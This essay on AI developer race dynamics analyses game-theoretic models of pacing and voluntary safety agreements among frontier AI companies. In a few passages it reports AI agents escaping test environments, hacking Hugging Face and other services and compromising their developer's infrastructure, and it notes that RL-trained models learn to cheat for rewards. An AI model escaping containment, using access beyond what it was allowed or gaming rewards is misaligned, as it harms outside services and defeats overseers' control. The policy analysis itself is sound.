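Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can change how its rivals behave, which he calls the "race to the top". He reasons that the danger of AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their models. In his view, a company that does this well can publish its methods for others to use, and rivals will also copy its good practices because recruits, customers and the press reward them.

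Amodei's main example is recruiting. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. The leading company has the most influence over its rivals, but it also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. A company that isn't leading can still set an example, though Amodei thinks the example has less effect.

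Rivals will copy a company's safety practice to keep staff and customers only if outsiders can see the practice and copying it costs less than losing them. Suppose a company without the practice loses recruits worth $80 million a year. It will adopt the practice if that costs $50 million, but it won't accept a delay that costs $1 billion in sales. Delay is especially hard to spread this way, because a rival that also delays loses the advantage it gained when the first company slowed down.

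### Which practices spread

Some of Anthropic's less burdensome practices seem to have spread, including its 2023 safety policy, if Anthropic is right that rivals followed it. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), whether or not other companies did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). But OpenAI had its own reasons to agree, because its agents had just caused a serious security incident.

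Examples in which a company gave up more have influenced competitors less. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. OpenAI still released ChatGPT before the public could use Claude. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional safety commitment in February 2026, it gave competition as one of its reasons, so in that case competitors influenced Anthropic.

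The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own experience, which is first-hand but not neutral. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that it could mislead rivals. Applicants want to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision. Rivals might still copy the practice, which would usually be good, but they would be choosing what to copy by how it sounds in an interview.

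### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. On August 18, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. It also said the new security work had been very costly and had delayed its research.

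On August 7, OpenAI also restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, but they show how easily a company can slow one model without slowing its research as a whole. OpenAI concludes that when new controls block one use of computing power, it will be put to other uses.

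The shift may still have made OpenAI's work safer, because experiments on a weaker model are less dangerous and the company gave safety work priority in the move to the secure environments. But the restrictions didn't delay GPT-6 Astra for long, since OpenAI announced it on September 3 (Forlini, 2026), less than four weeks after imposing them.

The July repairs also proved insufficient. In late September, OpenAI paused training again after its agents escaped from a secure environment for a second time, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

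Both pauses followed security failures, so they are weak evidence about whether a company will slow down for everyone else's benefit. A company with no rivals would also have shut down systems that its own agents had compromised. OpenAI's example also had no immediate effect on its closest competitor, Anthropic, which said in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

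### Anthropic's delay

By the end of November, Anthropic had changed course, and Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

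Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to working on safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. These transfers could matter more than the six-week delay, because a delay may add little safety if the same people keep doing the same work.

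Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which is more than four times as long.

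Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, finishing six weeks after two otherwise equal rivals would lower a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 31%. Investors didn't seem worried. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and its shares could have risen for many other reasons.

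Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, and one commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that announcing a fake pause so publicly would be risky, since an employee could expose it. Embedded evaluators could also check the company's training plans, if it let them see the plans and publish their findings.

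### How much time the delay buys

Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the six-week delay. Amodei expects this research to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, Rojas reports. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it will make up for nearly all of the lost time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

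The 14-day wait could do more, because it applies again to each new model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with very uncertain results, and Lifland's group favours a much stronger slowdown. But OpenAI's August figures support the general idea that a company can continue most of its research when it stops one part.

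If the delay is that short, Anthropic also loses very little, since a rival gains almost nothing from three extra days. Slowing down could still be worthwhile, because Anthropic wanted to improve its security before it had a more powerful model for someone to steal, and six weeks of security work is useful even if the model arrives only three days late.

Lifland's larger objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so even all the American developers together probably couldn't slow down long enough without an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement.

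Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over how long it will take to learn to make such AI safe. If a few extra months of work would make a large difference, a company with a short lead can do some of that work by slowing down alone, but if it takes many years, no company's lead is nearly long enough.

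### Should a careful company stay near the front?

Mowshowitz objects that while Anthropic's example pushes rivals towards better safety practices, its models also push them to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so for anyone who agrees, copying them does little to make up for a faster race. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, so Anthropic may not need to lead. He replies that it would have less influence there, but nobody has measured how much less.

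Anthropic's defenders can also ask who would take its place. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley imagines that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and only 60% if another company does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

(1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 60%) ≈ 67%

If Anthropic stops, the chance falls to 60%. Stopping would be better only if it raised the chance of success for Anthropic's rivals above 67%, for example because they felt less pressure to hurry.

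This calculation assumes that only the winner's AI matters. The answer changes if any developer's AI can cause a disaster by itself, as in Gan's model. Suppose Anthropic has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster and each of two rivals independently has a 60% chance. The chance that all three avoid one is 29% (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6). If Anthropic stops, the chance rises to 36% (0.6 × 0.6), even though Anthropic is the most careful of the three. The case for staying in the race is therefore strongest if the main danger comes from whichever company builds superintelligence first, and weakest if it comes from accidents that any powerful model could cause, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

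## When rivals would slow down together without being forced

At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In another session, he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both said they would like more time. The moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to make. He said he was "very confident that we can work out" a solution if the competition were only between him and Hassabis, according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

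Both men described conditional restraint, which means slowing down only if rivals do the same. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has since said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026.

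A company gives up nothing by saying that it would stop if everyone else did. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have studied whether companies that care only about profit would keep to a joint slowdown that nobody enforces.

### A model of pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress, so two years of racing add 2 units. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of safety research and how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed rate, g. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a company that races.

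There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing models remain too powerful until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate:

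e^(αA − βB)

α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. In the model, α is larger than β, so both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose r = 0.15, α = 0.30, β = 0.20 and g = 0.5, all measured per year, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. The companies start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as safety does, the value of each company is this multiple of its current annual profit:

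1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

If both race forever, profits grow faster but may end at any moment, and the value is:

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) = 1 / (0.05 + λ)

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Only pacing |

The last column shows which kinds of behaviour are an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its plan if the other keeps to its own.

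### Why companies can race when both would rather not

The boundaries between the three regions come from comparing the danger a company avoids with the growth it gives up. When both companies pace, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in growth, or 5% a year. Below a hazard of 0.05, both prefer the growth, so no promise to pace is credible.

A company that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α or 15% a year, because its rival's progress doesn't slow. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 0.15.

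At a hazard of 0.10, both companies would rather pace together, which is worth 10, than race, which is worth 6.7. But if one of them is sure to race, slowing down doesn't help the other. When the two are level, the racer alone determines how far capability runs ahead of safety, so the careful company faces the same danger and earns less. A company that is ahead can keep the frontier safe until its rival catches up, but even if the rival never did, pacing would be worth only 5 to the leader, so it would race as well.

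Hassabis and Amodei seem to describe this position. If they mean what they say, they believe the hazard is above the lower boundary, but their companies could still race indefinitely. The middle region resembles the stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to.

In the middle region, both companies can keep pacing under the threat that if either starts racing, both will race forever. A company that starts racing gets a value of 6.7 instead of 10 if its rival responds immediately. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

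If one company starts ahead, it waits for the other to catch up, and then both pace. With a hazard of 0.10, two companies at the same level would pause for up to about 3.2 years to let safety catch up, but they would rather keep racing if safety needed longer. A slowdown is therefore easier to sustain if it starts before capability is far ahead of safety.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because companies have to give up less growth. If safety advanced at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the hazard above which pacing is possible would fall from 0.05 to 0.02, so companies could pace at a hazard of 0.03. The hazard above which racing is no longer an equilibrium would fall from 0.15 to 0.06, so racing would not be an equilibrium at 0.10.

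How long AI developers keep their advantages also matters. If rivals copy each advance quickly, a company's own progress adds less to its profit, which roughly corresponds to a lower α. Reducing α from 0.30 to 0.25 lowers the boundaries to 0.025 and 0.125. If customers switch easily to the best model, progress becomes more rewarding and falling behind more damaging, so α and β both rise. If both rise by 0.10, the lower boundary stays at 0.05 but the upper one rises to 0.20, so racing can continue at hazards that would otherwise have ended it.

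In the model, danger matters only through its effect on the companies' profits. At a hazard of 0.03 a year, racing is the only equilibrium, even though it carries a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. Most of the people who would suffer have no say in whether the companies race. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about harm to society would find it easier to slow down together.

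Even companies that cooperate may choose something riskier than pacing. In the example with a hazard of 0.10, both could earn more by taking long turns racing beyond the safety threshold. Each would tolerate the other's turn because its own would come later.

### Hidden models

The threat to race works best if each company can immediately see what the other is doing. In practice, developers can work on a model for months before releasing it, and rivals may not know how good it is. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the new capability earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival.

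A company can then race in secret for the whole lag before its rival responds, which gives it a lead that the rival can't close by racing at the same speed. The table shows the longest lag at which pacing can last in the example, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 1 year |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |

Hidden models are therefore a serious obstacle to pacing when the companies only slightly prefer it, but a minor one when they strongly prefer it. At hazards of 0.15 or more, pacing can last no matter how long the lag is.

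Real AI companies probably have less time than the table suggests. In the example, profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race, whereas Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year. If profits, hazards and discounting all changed ten times as fast, every lag in the table would be a tenth as long, so 5.8 years would become about seven months. The model also assumes that a hidden capability is harmless until a company deploys it. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a company that races in secret may endanger its rivals before they know it is racing.

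A company can shorten the lag by letting outsiders see its unreleased models. An evaluator working inside the company could report on them without the company having to sell them or publish its methods. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger, but the teams in that model can't respond to what rivals do later. When companies can respond, the same information helps because it lets them punish a rival that stops cooperating.

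### How far rivals go when everyone can see a stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which companies can't adjust their speed. Each advances steadily until it stops for good. The danger comes from developing new technology, not from having it, so the danger ends once both have stopped.

Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 3% if its rival stood still, and would carry a 2% chance of disaster. The company should continue, but it should stop once the chance of disaster exceeds 3%. The ceiling in this model is the point at which two equally advanced companies would each want to stop if the other stood still.

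If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the ceiling. Once one company stops there, the other would stop too, because going further without a rival is not worth the risk. Each company knows this, so it has no reason to continue. The same reasoning works for any number of companies.

The ceiling may still be much higher than the level the companies would reach without competition. In one of the paper's examples, both the market and the hazard grow as a company's technology advances. If the companies always split the market evenly, they stop after 1.0 unit of progress. If a company that is one unit ahead takes 73% of the market, the technology advances to between 1.9 and 3.5 units. Customers who readily switch to the better product therefore push the companies further into danger, even if the companies can see when their rivals stop.

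### When news of a stop arrives late

A company that stops before its rival notices loses business as the rival's technology keeps improving, and the rival's continued development may still cause a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing is extremely dangerous and leads to disaster after one period on average. If both companies stop immediately, each is worth 10 times its current profit per period. If both race forever, each is worth about 1.2 times that profit, and a company whose rival never notices that it has stopped is worth only 0.7 times. A company that stops first is worth 4.7 times if its rival notices after one period on average, because the rival then has a 50% chance of stopping before a disaster.

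In this example, stopping first beats racing forever if the average delay is less than 15 periods. With longer delays, racing until disaster is one equilibrium, but there are others in which both companies stop. With shorter delays, they always stop eventually, but they may race for a while as each waits for the other to stop first, because the last to stop ends up with better technology. The faster the news travels, the less a company gains by waiting, and the sooner they stop.

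The delay can be as long as 15 periods because racing is so dangerous here that a company has little to lose by stopping. It must be shorter if the danger is smaller or progress is more profitable.

### Three levels of trust

Companies may also doubt that a rival would stop even if it saw them stop. The rival's leaders might not believe in the danger, or they might want to win whatever the consequences. Fudenberg and Koh represent this doubt by giving each company some chance of being a type that never stops. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with an average delay of two periods.

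| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What willing companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | They may both stop immediately or both race forever |
| Above 17% | Racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows |

In the middle zone, neither company would stop first, but both would stop on an agreed date if each expected the other to. In the top zone, a company gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely to keep racing. This limits how often both can race forever. If each company has a 50% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most about 4%.

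These percentages are surprisingly low because the example makes racing almost suicidal. With a smaller hazard, companies would need much more trust.

### Why more transparency can backfire

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival responds sooner. But it also makes breaking an agreement to stop together less risky. A company can keep racing past the agreed date until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and faster news shortens this dangerous period. If both companies do this, each waits for the other and neither stops.

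Suppose a company sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If confirming whether the rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 periods on average, both can stop on an agreed date, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. Between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, waiting is attractive enough to ruin the agreement, but stopping first is still too risky, so they race until disaster. Below about 0.6 periods, stopping first is worthwhile. A large improvement in monitoring therefore helps, but a modest one can make matters worse.

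This problem depends on distrust and on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Real pauses are reversible, so a company that stopped on the agreed date and found its rival still racing could start again and would lose much less than in the model. In the pacing model, where companies can change speed and don't doubt each other's motives, a shorter lag only makes cooperation easier. The danger of partial transparency is therefore a reason to make monitoring fast, but only a weak reason to avoid it.

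Reversibility also has disadvantages. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if companies can restart, the threat of doing so can support an early stop but can also sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

They also consider what happens if danger remains after everyone has stopped. A company then has to live with the existing danger whatever it does, so it cares only about how much more it would add. It stops when the percentage gain in profit from another step is less than:

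increase in hazard / (r + existing hazard)

Companies that already expect to lose everything have less reason to be careful. Suppose r = 0.10 and a step adds 0.02 to the hazard. A company facing an existing hazard of 0.05 stops if the step would raise its profit by less than 13%, while a company facing 0.40 stops only if the gain is less than 4%.

### More than two companies

The pacing model has two companies, but several companies are at the frontier and others are close behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China, where open-weight models are catching up.

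A small group of leaders could still gain time for safety research by slowing down without the companies behind them. Suppose the leaders halve their speed and open-weight developers, who are four to six months behind, keep advancing at the leaders' old pace. The open-weight developers would catch up in eight to twelve months, or later if they depend on distilling the leaders' models. The leaders could then resume racing. But a deal that everyone expects to end in a year is harder to sustain, because each company has a reason to break away just before the end.

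Companies also differ in strength. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that each choose once between racing and pausing. In some cases, the leader pauses because it fears a disaster and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The pacing model avoids this outcome because a laggard can change its choice. The laggard can race until it draws level, and then it has the same reasons to pace as the leader.

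That solution fails if being ahead helps a company pull further ahead. In the pacing model, a company that breaks away keeps its lead, but the lead doesn't grow while the other company races at full speed. With recursive self-improvement, a few months of secret racing could leave the rival too far behind for its response to matter, and the threat of that response would then no longer hold the agreement together.

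### An unknown danger

The companies in these models know the hazard exactly. In the pacing example, they race permanently if the hazard is 0.03, while pacing becomes possible if it is 0.10, but nobody can estimate the real danger accurately enough to tell such numbers apart.

People might not respond to the correct number anyway. The online race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with volunteers has the same three regions. For players who never change their move, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* puts the middle region between maximum risks of 51.5% and 92.1%. The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% were near opposite ends of that region but played almost identically. Companies can afford better analysis than the volunteers could, but the result is a reason to doubt that they will slow down as soon as the danger justifies it.

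### Safety research at a fixed speed

In the pacing model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. Amodei (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". If he is right, a pause at the wrong time slows safety research too, and the threshold hardly moves while the companies wait.

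Amodei thinks current AI models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, so a slowdown would be much more useful now than it would have been earlier. Companies can also speed up safety research by assigning more people to it, as Anthropic has done. In the model, faster safety research would reduce the danger directly and also make it easier for the companies to keep an agreement.

AI that accelerates capability research has the opposite effect. If it raised the companies' top speed by 30% without speeding up safety research, the lower boundary in the pacing example would rise from 0.05 to 0.08, because the companies would have to give up more growth to stay level with safety. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, this problem disappears.

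### Companies that disagree

Some of the people who would have to agree to a slowdown seem worried. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. According to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But within days of the chief executives' statements in September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown.

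One sceptical company can prevent pacing. Suppose one company in the example believes the hazard is 0.10 and the other believes it is 0.03. The sceptic thinks racing is worth 12.5 and pacing only 10, so it will race even if it completely trusts its rival. The worried company expects this and races too. Better monitoring wouldn't help, since the worried company would only see that the sceptic was racing.

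The worried company can't easily persuade the sceptic, because it would gain from a rival's slowdown whether or not its warnings were true. A public accident is more convincing. Amodei says the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing ability to build its own successors persuaded him that AI companies must slow down. He urges every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had happened to them.

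## Voluntary agreements between AI developers

Even if AI companies would all prefer to slow down together, they still have to agree on what slowing down means. An agreement can change their incentives only if it has a measurable limit, a way to check compliance, a consequence for breaking it, and enough members to matter.

The check and the consequence work together. If breaking the limit is worth G to a company, the chance of getting caught is q, and a company that gets caught loses F, then the company will keep its promise only if:

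q × F > G

Gan's model of three developers suggests how large the penalty F might have to be. If all three had adopted the common rule, which nearly halts capability research, one of them could secretly speed up and raise its expected payoff by about 2.7% for the first month it gained. Almost all of that increase comes from better odds of winning the prize. For a company that expects to be worth $1 trillion, it is about $27 billion. If the company had a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion. No industry body could collect such a fine, but rivals could impose a similar loss by starting to race again.

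The table applies the four requirements to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Limit | Check | Consequence | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None on speed | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | None | Five developers and NVIDIA |
| Embedded evaluators | None | Outsiders working inside the company | Bad publicity | Anthropic, with OpenAI promising to follow |
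| Perplexity limits | A ceiling on how well models predict text, not yet set | Not specified | Not specified | None yet |
| Windfall clause | None on speed, but a smaller prize | Company accounts | A lawsuit, if the promise is a contract | Any company that signs |
| OpenAI's charter promise | Stop competing when a careful rival is close to success | OpenAI's own judgement | None | OpenAI |

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

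The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a short voluntary agreement that President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Five of the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) develop AI models, and the sixth is the chip designer NVIDIA. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls that companies with frontier models should have:

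1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

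The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They wrote that they were "committed to doing this" and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Gan notes that companies don't have to publish their audit results.

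Some of the signatories were already doing much of what they agreed to. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading developers had internal controls before they signed, and that these don't always work, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

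Even a voluntary promise can have some legal force. American laws prohibit companies from deceiving consumers or investors, so a company that falsely advertised that it had been independently audited could be sued. But these laws only require companies to be honest about what they do, so a company could still leave an agreement openly.

### Why the accord leaves the race unchanged

In Gan's model, the agreement doesn't slow the race because it doesn't change the prize or the value of reaching it early. Each developer still chooses to put 50% of its computing power into capability research.

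Audits could still make the race safer if they led companies to do more safety work. Raising every developer's share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 54%. That 21-point fall is slightly larger than the fall when a single developer almost stops its capability research while the others continue. It would be larger still if the developers didn't respond to the extra protection by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of disaster would be 4%.

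Similarly, developers speed up if audits make safety research more productive. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of disaster would fall to 63% at the developers' old speed, but would be 66% at their new, faster speed.

The accord doesn't set a minimum for safety spending, so these figures show what audits might achieve under much stricter terms. The model also leaves out the most direct benefit of an audit, which is that someone may find a broken control before an AI system gets past it.

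### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's plan calls for embedded evaluators, who would work inside an AI company all year rather than visit from time to time like ordinary auditors. They would check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

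Embedded evaluators could help rivals trust that a company is keeping to an agreed limit, though the evaluators don't impose limits themselves. Rivals can't see a training run inside Anthropic, but an evaluator with access to the company's records could tell them whether it had kept to the limit. Answering only yes or no would also help rivals less than METR's review did.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while a developer can ask evaluators it invited voluntarily to leave. The developer can also restrict what they publish, as Anthropic did when it removed the most informative evidence from METR's report. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish their commitments, the auditing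 will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

A contract between several developers could solve part of this problem. Each developer could give up the right to dismiss its evaluators without the others' consent, and allow the evaluators to tell the other developers about any breach. Anthropic's promise is unilateral, so it has no such terms.

### A limit based on perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that could serve as a limit. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training teach it to be an assistant. Researchers show the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

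loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely options. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should compare their progress by how well their models predict and use this measure in shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, which show competitors more clearly where the company stands. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on private computer code fell from about 0.99 for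 GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal based on this measure. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

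### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises Kaplan's three reasons.

One problem with a ceiling on perplexity is that perplexity misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. Under such a ceiling, GPT-4.5 would have counted as the more dangerous model.

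Companies could also raise or lower the test score by changing how they train a model or format the test. A ceiling would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Models trained this way can learn to cheat to earn rewards.

A test run by outsiders would make cheating harder. Each developer currently measures loss on its own private code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, according to Kaplan. Embedded evaluators could test every company's models on the same hidden text. They would have to measure loss per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently. This test still wouldn't capture reinforcement learning.

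Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a ceiling that kept companies from improving perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, which have been gaining 14 points a year, they would still gain about 7 points a year under the ceiling. That would be a large slowdown from one rule, but Ivanov calls it an upper limit, because companies that couldn't improve perplexity would work harder on everything else, and doubts whether the result applies to closed models at all.

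Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would close the biggest loophole, but the companies would then have to agree on several limits. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to show that a company had broken a promise.

### Agreements about the prize

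Developers could also make winning the race less valuable instead of limiting their speed. The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would make companies share any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year. Even NVIDIA, which earns operating profits at a rate of about $310 billion a year, would owe nothing, so a company could sign today at no immediate cost.

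In Gan's model, such a clause would slow the race much more than the accord does. If the winner gave away two thirds of its prize and didn't care where the money went, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 49%. But a clause that applied only to trillion-dollar profits might leave most of the prize untouched, and it wouldn't reduce prizes other than money, such as power or fame.

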